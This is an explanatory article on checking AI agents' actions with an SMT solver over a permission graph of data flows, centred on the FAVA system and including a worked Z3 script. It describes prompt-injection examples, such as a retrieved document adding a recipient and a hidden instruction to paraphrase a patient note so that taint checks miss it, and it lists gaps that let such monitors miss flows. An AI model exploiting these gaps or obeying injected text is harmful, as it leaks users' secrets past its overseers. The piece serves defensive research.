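# Checking AI agents' actions with an SMT solver over a permission graph of data flows

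## Why is a list of allowed tools not enough, and what does an SMT solver do?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. Those tools may read files, run commands, query databases or send messages, so an agent's mistakes can do damage well outside the chat. The simplest way to limit an agent is to list the tools it may call. A newer kind of check covers the whole run, using software that keeps a permission graph of what the agent has read, what it has done and where data has moved. Before each consequential action, the software uses an SMT solver to check whether the action would break a written policy. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together.

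Suppose an agent writes a weekly status report. Its owner allows it three tools: one reads files in the project folder, one writes files there, and one uploads a finished report to a shared site. The agent reads a configuration file that contains a database password, copies the configuration, including the password, into an appendix of the report, and uploads the report. A checker that compares each call with the list of allowed tools flags none of them, even though the upload puts the password on a site that people outside the team can open.

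The write and the upload are effectful actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the model. The configuration file is a source, a place where data enters the run. The shared site is a sink, a place where an action can send data or take effect. The harm comes from the password moving from source to sink, and no single call contains that whole path. To detect it, a checker needs a label, here "secret", that stays with the password from the file into the report.

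Shortening the list doesn't help much, because the agent needs all three tools for its job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a similar assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. The assistant needs separate authorisation to read a record, pass it to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewer and deliver the result. They point out that permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it.

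The password leaked without any attacker, but an attacker can cause the same sequence through prompt injection, in which the agent obeys outside text as if the user had written it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the recipient the user approved, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but only the user or someone with the user's authority can add Bob.

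One simple remedy is to write "never upload passwords" into the agent's instructions. Models follow such instructions most of the time, but that isn't reliable enough for a security rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites results for ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance reached 88.3% with ContextCov, against 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. The paper also cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of repositories with rules on AI contributions, in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting the AGENTS.md file that loads automatically.

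### Labels and checkpoints

Computer scientists met the password problem long before language models. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access control of the time governed immediate access to an object and ignored the paths that information could take afterwards. Her alternative, information-flow control, gives every object a security class, whether the object is a file or a single program variable. A relation written A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. An operator written ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. When a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

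class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class that both may flow into and a highest class that may flow into both. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a subset of those three marks. Combined data carries the marks of all its sources, and data may enter an object only if the object has all of the data's marks. A summary drawn from a medical and a financial record carries both marks, so it may go into a file marked for both, or for all three, but not into one marked only "medical".

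In the password case, the report starts with no marks, and copying in the configuration gives it the mark "secret". The shared site's label is fixed with no marks, so the upload fails the test. Denning's model covers both objects with a constant class, like the site, and objects whose class changes with their contents, like the report. Since the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation is. Checking one step at a time works here, though it failed with the tool list, because the label records the history needed to check the last step.

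If labels could only accumulate, everything would soon be labeled secret. A practical policy therefore names sanitizers, which are trusted transformations, such as a redaction function, that can remove or change a label.

Information can also move without being copied. Suppose b is not zero and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. An agent can create one by reading a confidential file and letting its contents determine whether to send a harmless-looking message. A checker that tracks only copied text will miss this flow.

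A rule about flows also needs a component that applies it at the right moment. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described such a component, the reference monitor, for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share a computer and had to assume that one of them might be malicious. The reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list can be written as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and privileges such as read or write in the cells.

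Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He used these conditions to fault GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the period. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it didn't apply that check to most of the operating system's code, even when that code was acting for a user. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

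For an agent, the gateway serves as the monitor, intercepting each effectful action and either allowing or blocking it. Anderson's table alone would not have stopped the password from leaking, because the agent held every privilege it used. The method that combines the two ideas keeps his checkpoint, but the gateway also checks the labels on the data. Ensuring that the check runs every time is harder than it was in 1972 because, as Zhou and Zhang note, one agent action may set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services.

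### Satisfiability, by hand

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. The simplest ingredient is a Boolean variable, which is either true or false and can stand for a statement such as "the report contains a secret". A constraint is a condition on such variables, for instance "p and q are not both true". The solver looks for values that make every constraint true at once. The answer is sat if such values exist and unsat if they don't. When the answer is sat, the solver can print the values, which are called a model (unrelated to language models). A teaching script from TU Graz (2023) gives about the smallest possible example, with two variables a and b and the constraint "a and b". The answer is sat, and the model sets both variables to true. Adding the constraint "not a" makes the answer unsat.

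With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introductory article in Communications of the ACM, explains the usual alternative. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values must follow. For example, if "p or not q or not r" must hold, and p is false and r is true, then q must be false. When the forced values contradict each other, the solver goes back and changes a guess. If there is still a contradiction and no guess left to change, the answer is unsat.

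The "theories" extend this to statements about other things, among them numbers, strings and arrays, as *An overview of Satisfiability Modulo Theories and its applications* lists. A constraint can then require that a payment stay under a limit, or that a file path begin with "/tmp/". The introductory article gives a formula small enough to solve by hand, with a standing for a number:

not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5).

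1. The solver first hides the arithmetic. It writes p₁ for "a ≥ 3" and p₂ for "a ≥ 5", which leaves "not p₁, and (p₁ or p₂)".
2. The left part forces p₁ to be false. The right part then forces p₂ to be true. As pure logic, this works.
3. A separate arithmetic procedure examines the result, which requires a number below 3 that is also at least 5. There is none. The procedure returns a new constraint, "p₁ or not p₂", which expresses the fact that any number of at least 5 is also at least 3.
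4. The solver tries again. With p₁ false, the new constraint forces p₂ to be false, while the old one still forces it to be true. No guess remains to change, so the answer is unsat.

Replace the 5 with a 1 and the formula becomes satisfiable, with a = 2 as one model.

Whether sat or unsat means "safe" depends on the question. A programmer hunting for bugs might ask whether any input breaks a rule. Unsat then means that no input does, while a model is a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the rule. Someone who asks whether an action and the whole policy can hold together wants sat instead.

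Z3, which de Moura and Bjørner presented in 2008, is a widely used SMT solver. *Basic Commands*, a page of the Z3 guide, explains that Z3 has a third answer, unknown, for when it cannot determine whether a formula is satisfiable. A gateway needs a rule for such cases, such as failing closed, which means blocking an action whenever it cannot tell whether the policy allows it. Solvers also cannot guarantee a fast answer, because even the purely Boolean problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. In practice, though, modern solvers can check Boolean formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

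### The rules that developers write

The case for a solver depends on how complicated the rules for agents are, and a single ban on leaking passwords would hardly justify one. Developers' instruction files for coding agents give some idea of how complicated the rules get. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected public GitHub repositories containing a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENT.md. They targeted AI-agent projects that developers had created or actively maintained in 2026, and excluded repositories that were inactive, held no code, were stubs or had artificially inflated star counts. They then extracted and sorted the statements about what an agent may execute.

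Of the repositories, 90% had rules about order, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests. Such a rule is called an obligation, and it allows an action only after some earlier event. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface. A plain list of allowed tools can't express either kind of rule.

These figures describe written instructions and don't measure attacks or how often agents break the rules. The text of the paper also doesn't give the number of repositories behind the percentages. A share of repositories can make a rare kind of rule look common. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, applied very similar filters and published their counts: 64 repositories, 84 files and 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were rules for the agent. They found at least one rule that depends on several events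 in 81% of the repositories, which fits the 90% reasonably well, but such rules made up only 16% of all the rules. Another 29% concerned a single command, file access or network connection, which a much simpler check can handle.

Most of the ordering rules also look more like good working practice than security. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found test procedures in 75.9% of 2,303 instruction files and security in 14.8%. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that about 4.4% of the instructions in a different set of 12,110 files for the Cursor editor concerned security. Some rules do address leaks, such as one in the collection of Zheng and colleagues that forbids data from a project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords, from reaching the network. The surveys provide good evidence that agents need checks that take earlier steps into account,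 but weaker evidence that developers already write many rules about secret data.

Zheng and colleagues also found that 95% of the rules that span several events depend on something outside their own wording, which is a problem for any solver. For example, nobody can check "Run the full test suite before committing" without knowing which command runs the tests in that project. A language model can often find the command by reading the repository, but a solver cannot.

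FAVA (Formal Authorization for Verified Agents) divides the work this way. Zhang and colleagues, all at Zhejiang University, published it in July 2026. A language model reads the task text and the record of the run and extracts a Permission IR (intermediate representation), a structured record of the intent, assets, actions, obligations and sinks, with pointers to the evidence for each. Deterministic code turns that record into the permission graph. Z3 then decides whether the next action is consistent with the policy, and the gateway acts on the result, though it may also block an action that passes if the extracted record marks the task as risky or unclear. The formal guarantee begins only once the facts are in the graph. If the model misses the password in the configuration file, the graph contains no "secret" label, and the upload violates none of the solver's constraints.

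## How is the permission graph built and kept up to date?

The solver uses only the facts in the permission graph, so much of the difficulty is in getting the right facts into it. FAVA validates the graph before the solver uses it, and each new event in the run adds to the graph.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise notes.md in a file called summary.md, then post it to status.example.com. The project folder also holds a .env file containing a database password, and the policy forbids sending anything labeled "secret" over the network. The agent doesn't need the .env file for this task, but it can open it.

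### From task text to Permission IR

The language model reads the task text, the record of the run so far, and any execution contracts (written conditions on how the agent may carry out the task). In the Permission IR for the status task, the intent is to publish a summary, the assets are notes.md and summary.md, the actions are a read, a write and a post, and the sink is status.example.com. The obligations field is empty, but if the user had added "get Dana's approval before posting", that condition would go there. Zhang and colleagues define these five fields in their method section, but the list in their introduction omits sinks and adds forbidden actions and scoped allowances (permissions that hold only within stated limits).

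The evidence span for the sink points to the phrase "post it to status.example.com". Someone auditing a bad decision can check that phrase to see whether the model misread the task. The span doesn't prevent a misreading, though, because a model can attach a real phrase to the wrong field.

FAVA records events during the run in the same format, but fills in those entries directly from the tool calls, their arguments and their ancestry (which event led to which). A logged call that opened .env is stronger evidence than a model's interpretation of a sentence, and this difference later affects which edges count.

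### Nodes, edges and validation

Zhang and colleagues call the step from IR to graph "lowering", a compiler term for translation into a more explicit form. It uses no language model, so the same IR always produces the same graph. Assets become source nodes, effectful calls become tool nodes, and external targets become sink nodes. The table lists every field, with values for the post (node n4) and for the edge from the read of .env (n2) to the write of summary.md (n3).

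| Part | Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | id | unique identifier | n4 |
| Node | kind | context, source, tool or sink | tool |
| Node | op | the action, such as read, write or execute | send |
| Node | args, outputs | what goes in and what comes out | summary.md, status.example.com |
| Node | labels | security labels and the evidence for them | none of its own |
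| Node | requests | capabilities, either required or optional | net:send (required) |
| Node | time | timestamp or place in the order | 4 |
| Edge | src, dst | where the edge starts and ends | n2, n3 |
| Edge | type | data, control or parent | data |
| Edge | evidence | text span or event ancestry | the logged read and write |
| Edge | trust | observed, policy or inferred | observed |

Strictly, the mapping rules would also give status.example.com its own sink node. The example omits it because FAVA tests the capability that n4 requests.

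The post has no label of its own, but it can receive one along its incoming edges. A node has its own label if it carries direct evidence for one, or if the policy labels the resource that the node reads or produces. For .env, listing the file as secret in the policy is safer, because it doesn't depend on a language model noticing the password.

A data edge means that a value moved from one node to another. A control edge ties an action to a condition on the order of events, such as Dana's approval coming before the post. A parent edge records which event started which. Labels spread along data edges and along control edges that come from the policy, but not along parent edges.

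Despite their name, control edges don't capture the implicit flows that Denning described, in which a secret determines whether something happens. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan as a program before running it, can handle these flows when the plan contains the decision, because each step inside a branch or loop inherits the condition's label. If the agent sends a message only when a confidential file contains a certain word, the message also counts as confidential. In FAVA's setting, the choice may happen inside the language model, with no branch to examine, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to find all such flows.

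Suppose the user lets the agent send test totals from a private log to the team's Slack channel. FAVA turns this permission into a constraint that releases the label only within the stated scope, whereas a flat list would reduce it to "may post to Slack".

The validator then checks the graph's structure and evidence before anything reaches the solver. The paper doesn't list the checks. A structural check could plausibly catch an edge that leads to a missing node, and an evidence check could catch a label with no supporting passage. Neither would catch an omission, such as a missing "secret" label on n2, because the graph would still be well formed.

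The graph is also only as detailed as the events that FAVA intercepts. The prototype treats a shell command as a single sink. If the agent runs a script that reads .env and posts it, the graph contains one node for the command and no separate nodes for the read and the post.

### The graph before and after a secret enters

The task text mentions the read of notes.md, the write and the post, so the graph can contain those three nodes from the start:

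```
n1 read notes.md ---> n3 write summary.md ---> n4 post to status.example.com
```

No node carries a label, and the post breaks no rule. Now suppose the agent opens .env before writing the summary, perhaps to look up the address of the status site. FAVA appends n2 with the label "secret". When the agent writes summary.md with both files in its context, the graph gains an edge from n2 to n3:

```
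n1 read notes.md ------+
                       +---> n3 write summary.md ---> n4 post to status.example.com
n2 read .env [secret] -+        [secret]                 [secret]
```

The label spreads from n2 to n3 and on to n4. The post call and its arguments are the same as before, but it would now send secret-labeled data over the network. By the time the agent proposes the post, the run has confirmed the edges that began as part of the task, so the example treats all three edges as observed. They show a route by which the password could have reached summary.md, but they don't establish that it is there.

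### Which edges count in a decision

An observed edge comes from the record of the run, and a policy edge comes from the policy. An inferred edge is, in effect, a language model's guess that one thing influenced another. The solver uses only observed and policy edges, so inferred edges don't affect decisions. FAVA keeps them so that people can audit extraction errors.

Many edges can be read from logs without guessing, and Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, build their whole graph this way. When an item is stored and later read, they link the write to the read. When a tool result contains an identifier that a later call uses, they link the result to that call. They also link each call to its result and to the message in which the agent issued it. If an agent copies an instruction into a note at step 6 and opens the note at step 24, the two events are therefore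 neighbours in the graph. Across 454 pairs of an injected instruction and a later sensitive action, the median distance was 23 steps in the log and 12 in the graph.

A path like this still doesn't prove influence. In the runs with OpenAI models, Hossain and Haldar found no clear link between the size of the shortcut and whether the attack succeeded, after controlling for the number of steps, attack type and model.

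In the status example, the edge from n2 to n3 is the difficult one. The model read two files and then composed new text, and the log contains both reads and the write but doesn't show which file the sentences came from. A copy command would have left a clear record of the source and destination. Zhang and colleagues don't give a rule for this case. The example assumes that the runtime treats every file in the model's context as an input to whatever the model writes.

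Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) adopt essentially that rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, making each model message depend on every message in the history that the model received. They accept that extra edges may block more actions, because a missing edge would hide part of the history from the policy. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each argument of a call to its source and treats any source that matches no known event as adversarial. Both choices err towards blocking actions, unlike ignoring an inferred edge, which errs towards allowing them.

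There is still good reason to distrust the guesses, because a model that reads the run to infer edges also reads any malicious text in it, which lets an attacker influence what it infers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe a system called AuthGraph in which a language model records where each value seems to have come from. The checker searches the raw tool results instead of relying on those attributions. In their example, the user wants to book a flight, and a doctored hotel listing tells the agent to use flight code EVIL-123. The checker looks for that code in the flight search results, finds only FL-456 and FL-789, and detects the attack.

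FAVA could instead have let inferred data edges add labels while ignoring any inferred edge that would permit an action. A forged data edge can only add labels, so at worst it blocks legitimate work. A forged control edge is more dangerous if the checker accepts it as proof that, for example, the tests have passed.

FAVA ignores both kinds, so it can miss a real flow that was only inferred. If the edge from n2 to n3 had the trust value "inferred", the "secret" label would stop at n2, and the solver would not flag the post. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that missing data-flow edges can cause such misses. When they removed all of these edges, FAVA's share of correct decisions on 217 coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark fell from 90.8% to 25.8%. Removing every data-flow edge is a much bigger change than losing one, but the drop shows that FAVA's decisions depend heavily on these edges.

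### Why a summary stays secret

In the status example, summary.md has the "secret" label even if the agent wrote only about notes.md. Only a sanitizer specified in the policy, such as redact(secret) -> safe_text, can remove that label. Describing a language model's output as a "summary" doesn't remove it.

A summary can easily contain the information a label is meant to protect. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note "in polished analyst language" and put it into a research memo. The agent's memo gives the patient's cancer diagnosis and treatment in new words, so a search for the note's original text would miss them.

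NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' tool, compares meaning as well as wording. Where it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would still have acted without the suspect text. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. But it works on finished logs, so it couldn't stop n4 from running. *SPA* instead gives each step's output the combined labels of its inputs. Nobody has to judge whether a particular summary leaked anything, but harmless summaries stay restricted too.

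Under a sanitizer rule, text counts as clean if a trusted function produced it. In *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, a rule can require that the body of a report come from a successful call to a function named Sanitize, and the rule rejects an identical body from any other function. In the status example, the agent could pass summary.md through a trusted redaction function and post the result. The route from n2 to n4 would then run through the redaction, and the label would stop there. If the agent later pasted in a line from .env, that would create a new route and the label would return.

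Redaction functions also fail sometimes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain, in which an agent redacts a.txt, merges the result with b.txt, copies the merged file and sends the copy to an outside vendor. Copies and merges pass labels on as in Denning's model, and a redacted file stays sensitive only if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed.

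Their example gives a.txt a 0.9 probability of being sensitive, b.txt a 0.2 probability, and the redaction a 0.1 probability of failing. The redacted copy of a.txt is sensitive with a probability of at most 0.1, because the redaction has to fail. Merging that copy with b.txt produces a file that is sensitive with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A calculation that treats the three facts as independent gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the redacted file and 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 for the merged one. Both results understate the worst case, so a gateway that blocks at 0.3 would let the merged file through. Running the same redaction function twice doesn't lower the risk if it misses the same password both times.

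FAVA's labels are either present or absent, with no probabilities attached. Once the policy lists a sanitizer, the solver treats it as always effective. Zhang and colleagues count the sanitizer specifications among the parts of the system that users have to trust.

### Adding events without removing any

An action that was harmless at the start of a run can become dangerous later, as the post did once the agent had opened .env. Each event adds nodes, edges, labels or evidence, and FAVA never silently discards an established constraint. It runs the solver again immediately before the next effectful action, rather than relying on one approval for the whole task. If the agent deleted .env after reading it, n2 would remain, as it should, because the model has already received the contents.

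Zhang and colleagues state a formal property that follows from this. If the solver rejects an action on one graph, it will also reject that action on any larger graph that adds only taint, meaning labels and the flows that spread them. This holds because adding taint can't remove a forbidden flow. The property assumes that the policy and the set of required capabilities stay fixed.

It also excludes additions that can rightly turn a refusal into permission. These are trusted sanitizers, other approved releases of a label, and events that satisfy an obligation. Without that exception, an agent that was refused a commit because it hadn't run the tests would still be refused after running them.

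The agent in the status example might try writing a new summary from notes.md alone. The new file would also be labeled secret under the rule that a write inherits labels from everything in the model's context, because the context still includes the contents of .env. To write a summary without that label, the agent would need a trusted redaction function or a new session in which it never opened .env.

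A graph of one run ends with the run, but the files remain for later sessions. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that stores a confidential revenue forecast in its memory and, three days later, in a new session, puts the figure into a report. NeuroTaint saves labels with the stored content and restores them when the agent retrieves it. The FAVA paper doesn't describe a comparable mechanism. Without one, a later run could open summary.md as an ordinary file, unless the policy listed it as secret or the extraction step recognised the password.

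Within a run, the solver has to check the proposed action, together with the earlier events it may depend on, before the action takes effect. The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe works out the state that an action would produce and discards that state if it blocks the action. Palumbo and colleagues make each request wait until the policy engine has received every event on which the action may depend. FAVA's prototype does not cover concurrent tool calls or changes that happen between the check and the action. For example, another process could add the password to summary.md just after the solver has approved the post.

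### Another meaning of "permission graph"

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently. It defines a "source permission graph" as a map of which source may access which other source. The graph is G = (S, R), where S contains users, files, tools and the agent itself, and R is a set of ordered pairs from S. For example, if R contains the pair (user A, calendar A) but no pair for user A and calendar B, user A may access calendar A but not calendar B.

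An edge in this map is a permission, which can exist before the agent does anything, while an edge in FAVA's graph represents a flow, an ordering condition or a line of ancestry in one run. A missing edge in the map therefore forbids access, but a missing edge in FAVA's graph can hide a flow and let a forbidden action through.

A checker could use both R and FAVA's graph. To test whether a tool call sends data only where it is allowed to go, Siu and colleagues find the origins of each argument and require R to contain a pair for every origin and destination. They assume an ideal function that supplies the origins, and they list building a practical one as an open problem because it requires tracking information through neural networks. FAVA's graph approximates that function from the events FAVA can record. In the status example, the graph of the run would show .env among the origins of the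 post, but R would have no pair from .env to status.example.com.

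## How does the solver decide whether an action may run?

When an agent proposes an effectful action, FAVA adds the action to the permission graph and translates the graph and the policy into constraints. The solver, Z3, then looks for values that satisfy all of them. If it finds some, the action can have the access it needs without breaking a rule.

### The variables

The constraints use two kinds of Boolean variables. H[v,ℓ] is true when label ℓ is present at node v. A[v,c] is true when the solver grants node v the capability c. A capability is a request for one resource, written in a standard form such as file:write:/tmp/x, so that a rule about a file doesn't have to list every way an agent might refer to it.

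In the status example, H[n2,secret] means "the read of .env carries the label secret", and A[n4,net:send] means "the post may send data over the network". A graph with four nodes and two labels has eight H variables, plus one A variable for each capability a node requests. The labels whose H variables are true at a node form a set, much like the sets of marks in Denning's example of medical, financial and criminal records.

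The solver chooses values only for H and A. FAVA fixes everything else before the solver starts, including the edges, the evidence for each label and the capabilities each node requests.

### How labels spread

Algorithm 1 in the FAVA paper goes through the nodes one at a time, starting with their labels. Explicit(v,ℓ) is true when node v has direct evidence for label ℓ, and Source(v,ℓ,P) is true when policy P assigns that label to the resource involved. Pred(v) is the set of nodes whose labels can spread directly to v.

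Zhang and colleagues describe the propagation in words. The formula below is a reconstruction from their description, in which ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right":

```
Explicit(v,ℓ) ∨ Source(v,ℓ,P) ∨ (H[u,ℓ] for some u in Pred(v))  ⇒  H[v,ℓ]
```

The arrow means that a label must be present whenever there is a reason for it. If the arrow pointed only the other way, a label could be present only with a reason, but nothing would require any label, so the solver could set every H variable to false and approve any action. With the arrow as written, the solver may still add labels that have no reason, but extra labels never help an action pass, so they don't affect the answer. Arrows in both directions would give the same answer.

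*SPA* combines the labels of a step's inputs and adds a label that belongs to the tool itself. This added label serves the same purpose as Source in FAVA. For example, a tool that looks up salaries can mark its output as confidential even when its only input is a harmless employee number.

Each constraint refers only to nodes one edge back, and the solver combines the constraints to cover longer paths. This avoids having to list every path through the graph. The number of paths can grow quickly. For example, ten stages in a row, each with two parallel routes that pass through their own intermediate node, have 40 edges but 1,024 paths.

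Sanitizers are the exception to the propagation rule. If a node applies a trusted sanitizer for a label, Algorithm 1 follows the sanitizer's specification instead. For example, the specification redact(secret) -> safe_text replaces the label "secret" with "safe_text" on the output. Algorithm 1 treats each label separately, so if the input also had the label "pii" (personal information) and the specification didn't cover it, "pii" would still propagate to the output.

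### Required and optional grants

Next, Algorithm 1 processes the capabilities that each node requests. It adds a hard constraint, A[v,c] = true, for each required capability, because the node cannot run without it. Without these constraints, the solver could avoid every violation by withholding access. For the post, it could set A[n4,net:send] to false and return sat, although the post cannot run without the network.

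Optional capabilities become soft constraints, which the solver may break by incurring a penalty. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) gives an example in which the soft constraints are that a, b and c are each true, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The hard constraints are that a and c have the same value, and that a and b are not both true. Making a and c true forces b to be false, for a penalty of 2. Making b true forces a and c to be false, for a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4. Z3 therefore returns the first solution. The default weight is 1, according to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, a page of the Z3 guide.

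In FAVA, the soft constraints favour leaving out optional capabilities. Suppose the posting tool can also keep a local log, and makes an optional request to write a file for it. The solver denies that request, and the post can run without the log.

The rules that Zhang and colleagues publish only restrict grants, so the optimal solution under those rules grants no optional capabilities. Optional grants would matter only if a policy contained another kind of constraint, such as one that allowed a post only if the tool also kept a log.

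### Forbidden flows

The policy's forbidden rules come last. Each rule pairs a set of labels L with a sink pattern S. Two of FAVA's examples are `secret -> net:*`, which keeps secrets off the network, and `pii -> tool:slack.post_message`, which keeps personal information out of Slack messages. Match(v,S) is the list of capabilities requested by v that fit the pattern. For every rule and every node, Algorithm 1 adds this constraint, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

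```
¬( (H[v,ℓ] for every ℓ in L)  ∧  (A[v,c] for some c in Match(v,S)) )
```

For the status example, the constraint reduces to ¬(H[v,secret] ∧ A[v,net:send]). A node may hold the secret or have network access, but not both. If a node requests nothing that fits the pattern, the constraint holds automatically, so the agent may read .env under this rule even though the read carries the label "secret".

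Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the rule slightly differently, saying that a violation needs only "a protected label" at the node. The two versions agree when a rule has one label. If a rule has both "secret" and "pii", the formula allows a file labelled only "secret" to go out, while the description in words forbids it. Writing a separate rule for each label gives the stricter behaviour under either version. The formula is more useful for data that becomes sensitive in combination, such as names together with diagnoses.

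If the constraints are satisfiable, FAVA returns the capabilities that the solution grants. If they aren't, the gateway blocks the action, and a second solver pass recovers the violating path. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a check on the skills an agent can load, in which the solver's answers have the opposite meaning. The solver searches for a session, up to a fixed length, that breaks the required property, so unsat means that no such session exists.

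### The status example in three states

In the status example, the policy labels `.env` as secret and contains one rule, `secret -> net:*`. Only the post (n4) requests network access, so the rule applies only there. The reads and the write also require grants, but the rule doesn't match those grants, and the constraints below omit them.

Before the agent opens .env, the graph gives these constraints:

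```
H[n1,secret] ⇒ H[n3,secret]            notes.md flows into summary.md
H[n3,secret] ⇒ H[n4,secret]            summary.md flows into the post
A[n4,net:send] = true                  the post needs the network
¬(H[n4,secret] ∧ A[n4,net:send])       no secrets over the network
```

The post needs the network, so the rule forces H[n4,secret] to be false. Working back along the edges, the solver finds that H[n3,secret] and H[n1,secret] must be false too. Nothing in the graph requires any of them to be true, so the solver returns sat.

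Once the agent has opened .env and written the summary, the graph adds two constraints for the solver: H[n2,secret] = true, and H[n2,secret] ⇒ H[n3,secret].

1. H[n2,secret] is true because the policy labels .env as secret.
2. The edge from n2 to n3 makes H[n3,secret] true.
3. The edge from n3 to n4 makes H[n4,secret] true.
4. A[n4,net:send] is also true, because the post requires it.
5. The rule forbids the last two from being true together. The solver has made no guesses that it could change, so the answer is unsat.

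In the third state, a trusted redaction function, n5, processes the contents of .env before the agent's model sees them:

```
n1 read notes.md ----------------------+

+---> n3 write summary.md ---> n4 post
n2 read .env [secret] ---> n5 redact --+
```

The read is still secret, but the sanitizer's specification sets H[n5,secret] to false. Neither input to n3 now carries the label, so H[n3,secret] and H[n4,secret] can both be false, and the solver returns sat.

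The redaction has to come before the model reads the file. If the model also saw the original contents, the graph would have a direct edge from n2 to n3 as well as the route through n5, and the answer would be unsat again. An agent already in the second state can't reach the third by redacting .env afterwards, because FAVA keeps the old edge.

The following script checks all three states with Z3's Python interface. The variables h1 to h5 stand for the label "secret" at n1 to n5, and a4 stands for A[n4,net:send].

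```python
from z3 import *

h1, h2, h3, h4, h5 = Bools("h1 h2 h3 h4 h5")
a4 = Bool("a4")

s = Solver()
s.add(Implies(h1, h3))      # notes.md -> summary.md
s.add(Implies(h3, h4))      # summary.md -> post
s.add(a4)                   # required grant
s.add(Not(And(h4, a4)))     # forbidden flow
print(s.check())            # sat

s.push()
s.add(h2)                   # .env is secret
s.add(Implies(h2, h3))      # .env -> summary.md
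print(s.check())            # unsat
s.pop()

s.add(h2)                   # .env is secret
s.add(Not(h5))              # the redaction removes the label
s.add(Implies(h5, h3))      # redacted text -> summary.md
print(s.check())            # sat
```

Bjørner explains that the push command opens a local scope and pop removes whatever the script has added since. Course slides from the University of Waterloo describe a more flexible method, in which the programmer gives each constraint a Boolean tag and chooses which tags to switch on for a check.

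A gateway needs a way to withdraw a refused action's constraints because Algorithm 1 covers every node in the graph. If a refused post stayed there with its required grant, every later query would be unsat too, even one about a harmless file write. The gateway can avoid this by adding the proposed action in a local scope and removing it after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how their prototype handles refused actions.

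The formula represents the order of events through the graph's edges. If the agent had posted the summary first and opened .env afterwards, the graph would contain no path from n2 to n4, because the file's contents couldn't have affected a post already sent. The label would stay at n2 and the query would be sat.

### Obligations

Some rules concern the order of events without involving any secret. To allow a commit only after the tests have passed, FAVA adds the constraint

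```
A[v,commit] ⇒ Seen(tests_passed,v)
```

Seen(tests_passed,v) is true only if an earlier node in the run records that the tests passed. If an agent edits code, runs the tests successfully and then proposes a commit, Seen is true. The required grant A[v,commit] is also true and the constraint holds, so the solver returns sat. If the agent edits the code and proposes the commit without first running the tests, Seen is false. The constraint then requires A[v,commit] to be false, while the commit requires it to be true, so the solver returns unsat, even if the agent planned to run the tests afterwards.

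Before it calls the solver, FAVA has to work out the value of Seen from the run. If Seen were an ordinary variable, the solver could set it to true, and every commit would pass.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same device to check agents against a company's written procedures. In the paper's example, an agent books business travel and may choose business class only if it has established an urgent reason and found no economy seat. The system reduces the history to one fixed Boolean, business_allowed, and gives Z3 the constraint "if the class is business, then business_allowed is true". When the agent tries to book a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago without an urgent reason, business_allowed is false and the system blocks the call.

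Their manual also requires a distance check before any booking. They write this rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, with an operator called "weak until". A simplified version is

```
¬booked(x,y)  W  checked_distance(x,y)
```

This formula forbids booking a trip from x to y until the agent has checked the distance, and forbids it permanently if the agent never does. FAVA's constraint has the same effect on commits. But Anand and colleagues' formula also names the two cities, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. FAVA's printed example has no such variables, so an agent with two repositories could run the tests in one and commit in the other, unless the policy used a separate fact for each repository.

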